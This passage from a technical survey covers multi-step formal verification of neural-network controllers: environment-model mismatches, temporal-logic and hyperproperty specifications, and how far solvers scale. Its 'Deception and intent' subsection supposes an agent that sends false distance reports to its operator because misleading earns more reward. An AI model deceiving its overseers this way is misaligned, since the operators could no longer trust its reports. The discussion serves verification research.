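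When the team removed five random rays near the corner in simulation, the controller that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and one that had been safe in nine of ten real runs was safe in 83%. A model that allows such faults would therefore describe the hallway better, but these controllers violate the property in that model, so the correct output would have been a counterexample. The team tried to train a controller that could cope with the faults but did not succeed.

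### Aircraft that collide under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran, by contrast, deliberately chose a model that favored the system. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises once a second a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. In the version they studied, 45 small neural networks replace a very large lookup table. Researchers have long used these networks to test verification tools, but mostly to check single decisions, such as whether the networks command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof does not establish that the aircraft will miss each other.

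Bak and Tran modelled the closed loop under favourable assumptions. The other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed. The system's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed and makes each turn immediately, at exactly the advised rate. The sensors have no noise. These conditions are all more or less possible in real flight, as are many others, so the model is close to a pure under-approximation. A "collision" here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

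Their method rounds the situation to a grid before passing it to the networks, which leaves finitely many cases. It then works backwards from every collision, one second at a time, looking for a path that begins with the aircraft outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. The search usually found one in less than a minute. When they replayed the starting points with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case the system's own aircraft had already left the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

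The model contains no noise, delay or awkward manoeuvres by the intruder, so none of these can explain the failures. The failures occurred in an early prototype and are not evidence about any system in service. Random testing would have found some of them, but not the full range. In 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, no collision involved an own aircraft flying faster than about 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

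Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system has no collisions when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It carries over to the real world much less well than the counterexamples do, because it applies only to the rounded system, checks for collisions only once a second, and assumes that the intruder never turns.

The collision rate depends heavily on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million encounters for each type of intruder behaviour, varying both aircraft's speeds, the starting distance and the intruder's heading. About 8 encounters per million ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 411 to 599 when it turned at a constant rate, depending on the turn. (These rates treat the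 paper's figures as percentages, as in its column headings, because the figures don't make sense as the rates per million given in its captions.) They also propose versions of the problem with position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. They thought that even the full problem with a straight-flying intruder was beyond the tools of the time.

### One pendulum and two verdicts

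An assumption can be so ordinary that nobody thinks of it as part of the environment. ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition in which teams run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem from the 2025 round in which a pendulum starts tilted by 1 to 1.175 radians from upright and a network sets the torque at the pivot. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, the angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian. Four tools proved that this requirement holds, but the fifth, immrax, found a run that violates it.

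All of the tools may still be correct. In the problem as specified, the network reads the angle every 0.05 seconds and the torque stays constant in between. At the time, immrax could handle only a controller that reacts continuously, so its team analysed that system instead. Under continuous control, a pendulum that starts with the largest tilt and speed is still outside the limit at 0.5 seconds.

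Neither model contains the other, so a result for one doesn't establish the same result for the other. A controller on a digital computer works in steps, so the four proofs are the relevant ones for most real hardware. But if removing a delay of at most 0.05 seconds makes a property false, the property has little margin, and a computer with slightly different timing might also break it.

The tools also disagreed on a second problem, Attitude Control, where a network steers the rotation of a rigid body and must keep it out of an unsafe region for 3 seconds. Three tools proved that the network does this. The report is inconsistent about immrax. The tool "verified" the problem according to the text on its results, but found a violation according to its results table and the closing discussion. A year later, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) names the same difference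 in modelling and again singles out these two problems.

### When the simulator differs from the model

Developers often train a policy in a simulator, so they need to compare the simulator, the formal model and the world. Prebet and colleagues faced this problem in a public challenge on highway driving, which came with a written specification and a simulator called highway-env. They wrote their model from the specification and assumed that the car ahead may brake at full force at any moment. They proved that, in this model, a controller that obeys certain distance rules never hits the car ahead, however long the trip.

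They then trained a network in the simulator, and it did not crash in 1,000 simulated runs. Checking this network against the model took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 input regions where it breaks the distance rules. They produced 538 crashes in the unchanged simulator by sampling from these regions. When they altered the simulator so that other cars braked more often, the network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs.

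Prebet and colleagues explain why in their conference slides. The simulator moves the other cars by a formula from research on traffic jams that makes them brake rarely or never, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond to braking. The simulator also seems to start its runs from a small part of the possible situations. For both reasons, it covers fewer situations than the model. The model is closer to a real highway in this case, because real drivers do brake hard.

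Even the meaning of "brake" differed. In the specification it slows the car down, but in the simulator's default setting it lowers a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues noticed this and changed the setting before they trained their own network. A proof about the specification would not have applied to the agents that came with the challenge, because their "brake" only lowered the target speed.

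The team found another difference between the model and the simulator after retraining a smaller network with braking cars. The network had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but verification again led to thousands of crashes: 4,852 in the default simulator and 8,713 in the version with more braking. In 181 of the first group and 40 of the second, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, although the model implies that braking is enough to avoid a crash. The team attributes this to the simulator moving cars in small jumps while the model moves them continuously, so the length of a jump can determine whether two cars touch.

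Some researchers do without an environment model, which is attractive where nobody can write one down, as for an AI agent working on the open internet. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample trajectories and derive bounds on the probability of a violation, with a chosen level of confidence. Their method relies instead on the assumption that the sampled trajectories are representative of those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but the highway study shows how badly it can fail. In that study, 1,000 runs without a crash showed with 95% confidence that the crash probability in the default simulator was below 0.3%. Once the other cars braked, the probability was more than 300 times that bound.

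### Listing the assumptions and measuring them

Most of the mismatches above concern an assumption that can be stated in one sentence, so a reader can look for them without following the proof. Nearly all of these assumptions are about the start states or the transition relation. For each assumption, the reader should ask how it could fail and what measurement would show the failure. The list below answers these questions for the racing car.

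| Assumption | How it could fail | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Every ray returns the distance to the wall | A shiny surface deflects the ray | Scans from known positions along the whole route, compared with the geometry |
| The car does not slide sideways | The tyres lose grip in a turn | An external camera that tracks the car's path |
| The steering reacts ten times a second, without delay | The computer or the motor lags | Time stamps on each scan and each steering movement |
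| The hallway contains only walls | Someone opens a door or walks through | A log of the hallway over several days |
| The car starts within the 20 cm range | Someone puts it down elsewhere | The measured starting position of every run |

A mismatch between the environment model and the world can undermine a proof only when the world does something the model rules out. If the real car always started within 5 cm of the same spot, the assumption about its start would allow more positions than necessary, but the proof would still hold.

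The most direct test is to check whether the transition relation allows each recorded step, which consists of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. Suppose the cart is 3 m from the wall, sets a speed of 0.5 and is 2.2 m away at the next step. The disturbance must have been −0.3 m, so this one record refutes the model that limits it to 0.2 m. With the limit raised to 0.3 m, the guarantee covers five steps instead of seven.

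A record with no forbidden moves is weaker evidence than it looks, because small risks add up over a long run. If 3,000 recorded steps contain no forbidden move, the chance of one at any given step is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, assuming that the steps are independent and typical of later use. At 0.1% per step, the racing car would have a 7% chance of making at least one forbidden move over its 70 decisions.

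The comparison can also continue while the system is in use. The method of Prebet and colleagues can derive a check from the model that tests each observed step and detects when the environment stops behaving as modelled. In the highway study, the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched off their safeguard in most situations. They used a looser check instead, which tests only whether the cars are still in a situation that the proof covers. If they are, the safeguard blocks any network action that the distance rules forbid. With this safeguard, the network that had crashed in 99.6% of the runs with braking cars had no crashes in 1,000 runs.

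## Which safety properties can be written over sequences of states

Someone had to choose the distance rules that the safeguard in the highway study enforces, and every multi-step proof depends on a similar choice. The property has to be a formula about the numbers in the state, and some kinds of harm are much easier to express that way than others. The table groups the properties that researchers can already check by what each check needs, with examples for the cart.

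| Kind of property | Example for the cart | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | Below 2 m, the speed is zero | One copy of the network |
| No bad state for k steps | The distance stays above 1 m for seven steps | Seven copies, one per decision |
| Deadline | The cart gets within 2.5 m of the wall by step 5 | Five copies and a condition on several states at once |
| Always or eventually, with no time limit | The cart never gets farther than 5 m from the wall | An induction, or a search for a loop |
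| Comparison of two runs | Distances 10 cm apart lead to speeds at most 5 cm per step apart | Two copies side by side |

Many published requirements belong in the first row. Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties of DeepRM, a policy that assigns computing jobs to a shared cluster of machines, and each property was about a single decision. For example, DeepRM should not wait when half of the processors and memory are free and five small jobs are in the queue, and it should start a single large job when everything is free. Three of the four properties failed. Which one held is unclear, because the paper lists the small-job property as proved but then describes the proof as being about the large job.

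### Deadlines

Bounded liveness is the formal version of a deadline. Eliyahu and colleagues search for a violation with this formula, where G is true in good states:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₘ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The answer is SAT if some run of k states has no good state from the m-th onwards. With m = 1, a good state anywhere in the run satisfies the property.

They needed the deadline version for Pensieve because its input includes the number of chunks left in the video. That number falls by one at every decision, so no state can occur twice. The ordinary search for loops would therefore return UNSAT at every k, even for a network that always picked the lowest resolution. With the deadline version, they found violations of the property that Pensieve should leave the lowest resolution at some point when downloads are fast. For every k from 2 to 8, there is a run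 in which it never does.

A deadline does not fit the definition of a safety violation as a run that reaches a bad state, unless the state includes extra variables. For "within 2.5 m by step 5", the cart's state would need a step counter and the closest distance so far. A state is then bad if the counter is at 5 and the closest distance is still above 2.5 m. The same method works for any property that needs only a limited memory of the past.

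### Temporal logic

Writing a new search formula for every requirement soon becomes awkward. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation that builds properties of whole runs from statements about single states. In this notation, ○φ means that φ holds at the next step, □φ that it holds now and at every later step, and ♦φ that it holds now or at some later step. ψ U φ means that φ holds at some point and ψ holds until then. Here are two sentences about the cart in LTL:

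- "The cart gets within 3 m of the wall and stays there" is ♦□(d ≤ 3).
- "However long the cart has been running, it will be within 3 m again at some point" is □♦(d ≤ 3).

A cart that shuttled between 2 m and 4 m forever would satisfy only the sentence with □♦. The cart in the example satisfies both, because once it is within 3 m, its next distance is at most 2.7 m.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method that accepts any LTL formula whose basic statements are linear inequalities. The method also handles recurrent networks, which carry some numbers over from one decision to the next as memory, so the proof has to track that memory as well as the environment.

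The method combines bounded checks and loop searches with a search for invariants. An invariant is a set of states that contains every start state, that no step can leave, and in which the property holds. Finding one proves an "always" property by induction. One way to find an invariant is to collect the states the system can reach in one step, two steps and so on, until another step adds no new states.

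In one experiment, a cart had to balance a pole. The tool proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole within the angle limit for ever. It proved this for each of four limits from 4.5 to 18 degrees, in under 12 seconds each time. A network with a single layer of 16 failed at all four. The proofs cover only runs that start with the cart in the centre and the pole upright, and they use a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. The printed formula also limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that fell the other way would not violate it. This is probably a slip, since the formula for another experiment uses the absolute value, but only the code could confirm that.

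To save time, the tool first calculates quick lower and upper bounds and uses an exact solver only if they are too loose. In the paper's toy network, the output is always 0, but the calculated upper bound is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. Even loose bounds can show that a ReLU neuron is always on or always off, so the exact solver has fewer cases to check.

Hosseini and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones on a simulated lunar lander. The table gives the time in seconds to decide whether the lander's tilt is below 9 degrees at one particular step. The limit was 10,000 seconds.

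| Step | Older method | Previous best | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1,724.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| 7 | timeout | 159.9 | 99.2 |
| 10 | timeout | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

According to the abstract, the new method improves on the state of the art by an order of magnitude. The gain is larger than that at the first two steps, because the bounds alone are enough to settle the question. From step 4 to step 10, the new method is 1.3 to 4 times as fast as the previous best.

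The paper gives contradictory results for the two operator orders in another experiment, in which several agents have to reach landmarks. It reports that a time-limited version of ♦□ ("an agent reaches a landmark and stays") holds, but that the matching version of □♦ ("it keeps coming back to one") fails. In the formulas as printed, the first property implies the second, because the stay lasts t steps and begins within the first t steps, so it overlaps every stretch in which □♦ requires a visit. The text introduces the two properties in the opposite order from the formulas, so the labels are probably swapped.

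### Properties with no time limit

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable when the formula has no time limit, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This holds even for reachability, the question of whether a ReLU policy and its environment ever reach a certain kind of state.

This is because such a system can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Suppose the tape to the left of the machine's reading head holds the symbols 2 and 1, with the 2 nearest the head. One state variable can store them as 0.21. Dividing 1 + 0.21 by 10 gives 0.121, which adds a 1 next to the head. Multiplying 0.121 by 10 and subtracting 1 removes it. A second variable can store the tape to the right in the same way. Each of these steps is linear once the current symbol is known,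 and a small ReLU network can identify that symbol. The system reaches a "halt" state exactly when the machine halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it halts.

The imitation needs only one start state and an environment with no disturbance. Such environments are a special case of non-deterministic ones, so the problem is undecidable for those too. However, the imitation does need numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would eventually end, though usually far too late to be useful.

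Particular properties, such as the 5 m limit for the cart, can still be proved even though the general problem is undecidable. The general problem also becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed. Hosseini and colleagues show that a formula over a fixed number of steps reduces to a finite set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, and the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps. Given enough time, a solver can therefore settle any question about deadlines or about failures within the first few steps.

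### Ranges instead of hand-picked points

A formula can be easy to check and still cover very little. The Pensieve proof described earlier covered 111 combinations of inputs. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* calls checks of this kind point properties, because a person has to pick the points. (The label fits Pensieve better than Aurora, where the earlier queries already covered ranges of measurements.) The paper proposes symbolic properties instead, which have this form:

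for all x in X and all s within set bounds: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, X is a range of inputs, s is a small change to the input, and f measures how much the action changes. A robustness property requires that no small change in the input shifts the action by more than d. A monotonicity property restricts the direction in which the action changes. For example, if the measured download speed rises and nothing else changes, Pensieve should not pick a much lower resolution.

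To check such a property, the tool puts two copies of the network side by side, one with input x and the other with x + s. Solvers cannot handle Pensieve's choice of the highest-scoring resolution directly over a range of inputs. The tool therefore lists every pair of resolutions that would break the property and poses a separate query for each. With six resolutions there are six pairs in which the choice drops by three levels or more. (The written definition would tolerate a drop of exactly three levels, but the queries do not.)

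For Aurora, three solvers proved all three symbolic properties over the middle 70% of each input's range. Over the full ranges, two of the solvers ran out of time, and the third found violations of all three properties. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so the proofs cover about 4% of the input space by volume (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The tool also found a violation in CMARS, a policy that shares out radio capacity in mobile networks. A change of at most 0.001 in inputs that run from 0 to 1 moved its choice from 3 units of capacity to 29.

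These properties compare two versions of a single decision. The paper correctly notes that they hold at every step of any trajectory that stays within X. But like the single-decision proof about the cart, they do not establish where the trajectory leads.

### True properties that are worth little

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* acknowledges that a network that always produces the same action passes every robustness and monotonicity check. Multi-step properties have the same weakness. Suppose a cart's policy sets the speed to zero at every distance, with the same start states and disturbances as before. In its worst run, the cart starts 4 m from the wall and drifts 20 cm closer at each step, reaching the 1 m limit at step 15. It stays outside the limit for 14 steps, compared with seven for the moving cart, so it is twice as safe by this measure even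 though its policy does nothing.

A deadline separates them. Suppose that the cart must also get within 2.5 m of the wall by step 5:

□(d > 1) for the first seven steps, and ♦(d ≤ 2.5) within the first five

The moving cart satisfies both parts, since it is at most 2.48 m away after five steps. The idle cart fails the second part in every run. Even if it starts at 4 m and gets the strongest push towards the wall at every step, it has only reached 3 m by the deadline. The choice of deadline matters, because at step 4 the moving cart can still be 2.56 m away and would also fail.

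A property can also be vacuously true, meaning that it holds because its condition never occurs. Take "Whenever the cart is more than 6 m from the wall, it drives at top speed." Both carts start within 5 m of the wall. The property holds for the moving cart because it never goes beyond 5 m. It holds for the idle cart over five steps, but in a longer run that cart can drift past 6 m. The loop search on Pensieve would have produced a vacuous result. An environment model whose constraints contradict each other also produces one, because it allows no runs and therefore none that violate the property.

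Two quick tests catch most of these cases. The first is to have the solver search for any run in which the condition occurs, which should return SAT. The second is to repeat the proof with a policy that does nothing. If the idle policy passes, the property does not distinguish a useful policy from a useless one.

### Harm outside the state variables

A formula over states can distinguish two situations only if their states differ. The cart's state is just its distance from the wall, so a run in which the cart rolls over someone's foot can have the same sequence of states as a run in which it does not. Any formula over states is then either true of both runs or false of both.

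Eliyahu and colleagues treat the network's input as the state, so a property cannot refer to anything the network does not observe. For example, no property over Aurora's traffic statistics can require Aurora to leave a fair share of the link to other senders.

More state variables would solve this in principle. Hosseini and colleagues keep the state of the environment separate from what each agent observes, and their formulas refer to the environment. A model of the cart could include a person's position, and the property to be proved could require the cart to keep its distance from that person. Someone would then have to specify how people move, and that rule could be wrong, like any other part of an environment model. The proof also wouldn't cover harms that nobody thought to list, and for an agent that edits files and sends messages, the list has no obvious end.

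### Probabilities

Many safety requirements limit how often something happens, such as "the chance of a collision is below 1%". Formally, the total probability of the trajectories that violate the property must be below a limit. A bounded check cannot establish this because it treats rare and common trajectories alike.

Suppose the cart starts at 4 m and each disturbance moves it 0.2 m either towards the wall or away from it. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight disturbances, two bring the cart to 1 m or less by step 8. If each disturbance is an independent fair coin toss, the probability of this is about 0.8%. If the cart is on a steady slope that makes every disturbance push it towards the wall, the probability is 100%. The transition relation is the same in both cases. Adding state variables or copies of the system can't supply the probabilities, so somebody has to measure them and attach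 one to each step.

The policy can be random too. Eliyahu and colleagues leave such policies to future work and suggest methods from probabilistic model checking, which works with probabilities on transitions. One obstacle is softmax, the function that usually turns a network's scores into probabilities. It is not piecewise linear, so most solvers cannot represent it exactly.

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* partly works around this for Aurora, which draws its action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The query looks for two similar inputs, one with a mean of at least 0.25 and the other with a mean of at most −0.25. For such a pair, the first action is an increase and the second a decrease at least 48% of the time. (The paper gives about 40%, but its formula gives 48%.) Means of 0.24 and −0.24 would pass the check, but the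 direction would still reverse this way 47% of the time. A proof that no pair meets the query's thresholds therefore constrains only the means and sets no useful limit on how often the direction reverses.

### Information leaks and other comparisons between runs

Suppose a program copies a secret input, either 0 or 1, to a public output. The leak shows only when we compare runs with different secrets. In one run the secret and the output are both 0, and in another they are both 1. A program that always outputs 0 could produce the first run, and a program that always outputs 1 could produce the second. Neither of those programs leaks anything, so a list of acceptable runs would have to include both runs. The list would then accept the leaking program too, because it produces only those two runs.

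Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so whether a system has it can depend on all the system's runs together. LTL cannot express this kind of dependence, and neither can a stronger version of LTL that can express every regular property of single runs (*Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics*, 2025).

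Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL with variables for whole runs. Their logic, HyperLTL, can express freedom from leaks in one line:

∀π ∀π′ : π[0] =_{L,in} π′[0] → π =_{L,out} π′

In words, any two runs that begin with the same public inputs have the same public outputs throughout. Here π stands for a run, not a policy. The formula can also allow a necessary leak. For example, a password checker has to reveal whether the password was right, so its formula compares only runs in which both passwords are right or both are wrong.

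The solver can check this kind of hyperproperty using several copies of the system. It searches for two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs. For a learned policy and a horizon of k decisions, the query contains 2k copies of the network. Detecting some leaks also requires extra state variables. For example, a program that counts down from its secret number to zero before finishing always gives the same public output, but anyone who times it can work out the secret. The formula detects this leak only if the state records the time.

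Comparing several runs can also bound how much secret information a program leaks. If the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, it leaks at most n bits to an attacker who gets one guess at the secret, as long as no 2ⁿ + 1 runs have the same public inputs but all have different public outputs. Clarkson and colleagues leave general reasoning about probabilities to future work.

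Other hyperproperties are harder to check. One requires that every run has a matching run that looks the same to a public observer but has a dummy value in place of the secret. An UNSAT answer can rule out every bad pair of runs, but checking this property requires showing that each run has a suitable partner, and there may be infinitely many runs. Clarkson and colleagues give an algorithm for systems with finitely many states, so it doesn't cover policies with real-valued inputs, and they call the algorithm impractical for real programs.

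### Harm compared with what would have happened

People often count an event as harm only if things would otherwise have gone better. Under the usual formal definition, an action is harmful if its outcome is worse than the outcome a default action would have had in the same circumstances. A single run cannot show this because it contains only one of the two outcomes.

A property that compares the policy with a default can be written over two copies of the system. One copy runs the policy and the other runs the default, with the same start state and the same disturbance at every step. The disturbance w must be a state variable so that the formula can require it to be equal in both runs. For the cart, "the policy never causes a breach of the 1 m limit" becomes the requirement that whenever the cart under the policy is 1 m or less from the wall, the cart under the default is too. With standing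 still as the default, the moving cart violates this at step 8 of its worst run, when it is 0.9 m from the wall and a cart that had not moved would be at 2.4 m. This query is close to existing practice, since *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* already mentions comparing a policy with a safe baseline.

Whether a policy counts as harmful still depends on the default it is compared with. The idle cart never does harm if the default is standing still, but if the default is a cart that can reverse, it does harm at step 15, when it has drifted to the limit and the reversing cart could have backed away. The comparison also assumes that the disturbances would have been the same in both cases, which is reasonable for a slope but doubtful for other drivers, who react to what a car does.

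### Deception and intent

Under a common definition in philosophy, A deceives B about a claim if A intentionally causes B to believe the claim, the claim is false, and A does not believe it. Some parts of this definition are easier to write as a formula over states than others.

Suppose the cart also reports its distance to an operator. If the report is a state variable, a formula can express that the report is false by comparing it with d. The operator's belief is harder to express. In logics of knowledge, an observer knows a fact if it is true in every run that looks the same to the observer so far, and *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) shows that formulas about several runs can express this. But nobody can know something false, so expressing a false belief requires a further assumption, for example that the operator believes every report.

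There is no agreed way to write what the cart believes into the formula. Hosseini and colleagues remark that their logic could easily include a network's memory, but someone would first have to find out which numbers in that memory represent the distance. The alternative is to judge by behaviour. If two runs have the same report but different true distances, and the cart's speed fits the true distance in each, then the cart acts on information that its report contradicts. Checking for this means comparing two runs, which takes two copies of the system.

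Neither remedy works for intent. Formal definitions of intention typically depend on whether the agent would still have reason to act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed without the action. That depends on the agent's goals and the alternatives it had, but a verification query contains only the final weights. One cart might report false distances because its training data had wrong labels, and another because misleading the operator earned it more reward. If both ended up with the same weights, they would have the same trajectories, so any formula over any number of copies would be either true for both carts or false for both.

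A proof can avoid the question by showing that every report is within 10 cm of the true distance for k steps. The cart then cannot deceive anyone about its distance by more than that during those steps, whatever the reason for its behaviour. It could still mislead the operator with accurate reports, for instance by leaving out that the floor slopes towards the wall.

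## How far the proofs reach in network size, inputs and number of steps

Once someone has written a property down, a solver still has to prove or refute it in a reasonable time. The time depends on the size of the network, the number of inputs, how far each input may vary, and the number of decisions the proof covers. Published proofs are usually large in one of these respects and small in the others.

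### Network size and inputs

Eliyahu and colleagues list the neural network sizes of 13 learned systems that manage computers and computer networks. The smallest, DeepRM, has 20 neurons, and the largest, a database query planner called NEO, has about 1,500. At least nine of the 13 have fewer than 400. The team suggests that these networks can be small because experts prepare their inputs by hand, so the networks don't have to extract useful features from raw data. The team checked only three of the listed systems: DeepRM, Aurora with 48 neurons and Pensieve with 384.

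Much larger networks appear in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that mostly concerns single decisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes in parameters, meaning all the weights and constants in a network. Aurora has 1,537 parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered all 194 questions about a group of 11 networks for databases and video streaming, such as whether a network's prediction always stays within a set error. The largest of these networks has 37 million parameters, about 24,000 times as many as Aurora.

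The tools have also become much faster. The 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, originally took from seconds to days each to answer, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools running on graphics processors answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN did not answer 40 of 200 questions about two image classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters, a tenth the size of the largest database network. But these classifiers have 3,072 inputs, while the database networks have at most 308.

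The number of inputs matters partly because it limits how many combinations of on and off neurons a solver may have to consider. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 48 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs. The 48 lines cut the plane into at most 1,177 regions, and the network is linear within each region, so the solver never has to consider more than 1,177 combinations. With 30 inputs, as in Aurora, the maximum is about 270 trillion. Researchers therefore cut the number of inputs where they can. Ivanov and colleagues, for example, used at most 41 of the 1,081 laser rays from the racing car's sensor.

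### The cost of each further decision

A bounded check needs one copy of the network per decision, so checking k decisions by a network of n neurons takes one query about kn neurons. Eliyahu and colleagues report how run time grew when they searched for a loop in which Aurora never slows down under poor conditions.

| Decisions (k) | Neurons in the query | Time on one processor thread |
|---|---|---|
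| 1 to 3 | 48 to 144 | seconds |
| 4 to 6 | 192 to 288 | minutes |
| 7 and 8 | 336 and 384 | hours |
| 9 and 10 | 432 and 480 | no answer within 24 hours |

Between k = 3 and k = 8, the time rose from less than a minute to between an hour and a day, so each further decision multiplied it by between 2 and 10 on average. If this growth continued, a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only three to eight more decisions in the same time.

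The number of neurons doesn't fully explain the search times here either. Eight copies of Pensieve have 3,072 neurons, eight times as many as eight copies of Aurora, but the search for a violation on slow downloads took only about an hour. Much of the difference probably comes from the start states, since Pensieve's runs all began in much the same situation, while Aurora's could begin with any input.

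A k-induction proof can cover runs of any length while checking only a few consecutive steps. The proof of eventual decrease for Aurora used only five consecutive decisions. But nobody knows in advance whether a small k will be enough, and if it isn't, the computation required grows as it does in a bounded check.

### Longer runs from small sets of start states

Reachability tools cover more steps. In the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, most of the 12 problems lasted between 10 and 50 control steps, and one lasted about 500. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that no controller had more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs. The sets of starting states were often tiny, and some tools succeeded only after shrinking them further.

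| Problem | Control steps | Width of the start set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle: steer a simple car to a target | 50 | 0.05 in each position, 0.01 in heading and speed | three tools proved it in 8 to 16 seconds |
| Quadrotor: reach a set height and stay there | 50 | 0.8 in six variables, the other six fixed | one tool took 30 seconds, another 58 minutes |
| Docking: keep a spacecraft below a speed limit | 40 | 36 m in each position, 0.56 m/s in each velocity | no tool proved it for the full set |
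| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | about 500 | 0.1 or 0.2 in each of four variables | one tool proved it, with each range cut to 40% |

The last row covers 500 steps, but its reduced start set has less than 3% of the original volume. A third tool, JuliaReach, could handle the quadrotor only after each of the six ranges was cut to a hundredth of its original width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. It found a proof for the docking problem after the range of velocities was halved.

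The cart from the first section shows why a small start set helps. A crude tool might track the ranges of distance and speed separately, losing the information that a cart farther from the wall drives faster. From a start between 4 and 5 m, the speed is between 1 and 1.5 m per step, so the tool has to allow for a cart at 4 m driving at 1.5 m per step, which never happens. After one step it computes a range of 2.3 to 4.2 m, when the true range is 2.8 to 3.7 m. After two steps its range extends down to 1 m, so it can't rule out a violation, although the cart is safe for seven steps.

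The same tool can prove three steps when the start is between 4 and 4.1 m. Cutting the full start range into ten slices and checking each one could therefore extend the proof from one step to three, for ten times the work. Thinner slices wouldn't extend it further, because the disturbance widens the range again at every step. Even with a start at exactly 4 m, the tool can prove only three steps.

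The tools in ARCH-COMP keep track of most of the connection between state and action, so they lose much less precision at each step, though they still lose some. Slicing takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. Cutting each of the quadrotor's six variables into ten slices makes a million boxes, while the tool that needed 58 minutes used 1,024 boxes.

### Unlimited horizons from one step

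Some guarantees for runs of any length can be proved with a query about a single step, as with the cart's 5 m limit. For a larger system, the hard part is finding an invariant, a set of states that no step can leave. Researchers increasingly train a second neural network to describe one, then use a solver to check it.

Most VNN-COMP questions involve no environment, but a few are of this kind. Ladner and colleagues include 12 about learned sets of safe states for control tasks with two to six state variables. A solver must determine whether the set excludes all forbidden states and whether every step from it stays inside. Three tools settled all 12, finding that six sets met both conditions and six did not. Another 80 questions concern the stability of a small flying robot. Two tools settled all of them, 68 with a proof. The environment model for these questions is a small network trained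 to imitate the robot's physics, so someone would have to bound its errors before applying the proofs to a real robot.

These results show that verifying a long horizon does not always take much computation. But Marzari and colleagues note that this approach shifts the verification work to the learned set, which brings its own scaling problems and assumptions. The solver has to check the set over every state in a region, not just along runs from a small start set. In the published examples, the region has at most six dimensions.

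### What the theory says about the worst case

Verifying a ReLU network over a fixed number of steps is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a correct "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and the counterexample is the evidence. "Complete" means that every problem in NP can be rewritten as a question about a network without becoming much longer. Hosseini and colleagues showed that the general problem is undecidable when the number of steps has no limit.

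One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". VNN-COMP uses 100 instances of 3-SAT, rewritten as networks with one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron for the clause above can compute max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The other neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A tool solves an instance by finding an input of only 0s and 1s that makes every clause true. Four tools solved all 100 instances, the largest of which have 100 variables.

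NP-completeness doesn't make every question hard in practice. Eliyahu and colleagues give a worst case of 2ⁿ combinations for one decision by a network of n neurons, since each neuron can be "on" or "off". For k decisions the worst case is 2ᵏⁿ, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ for eight Aurora decisions. The solver finished in hours, so it must have ruled out nearly all of these combinations in bulk.

NP-completeness also doesn't prove that the worst case requires exponential time. Researchers who made that claim also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hard puzzles need only a number of clauses proportional to their number of variables, so under that assumption the rewriting above would carry the exponential growth in time over to networks.

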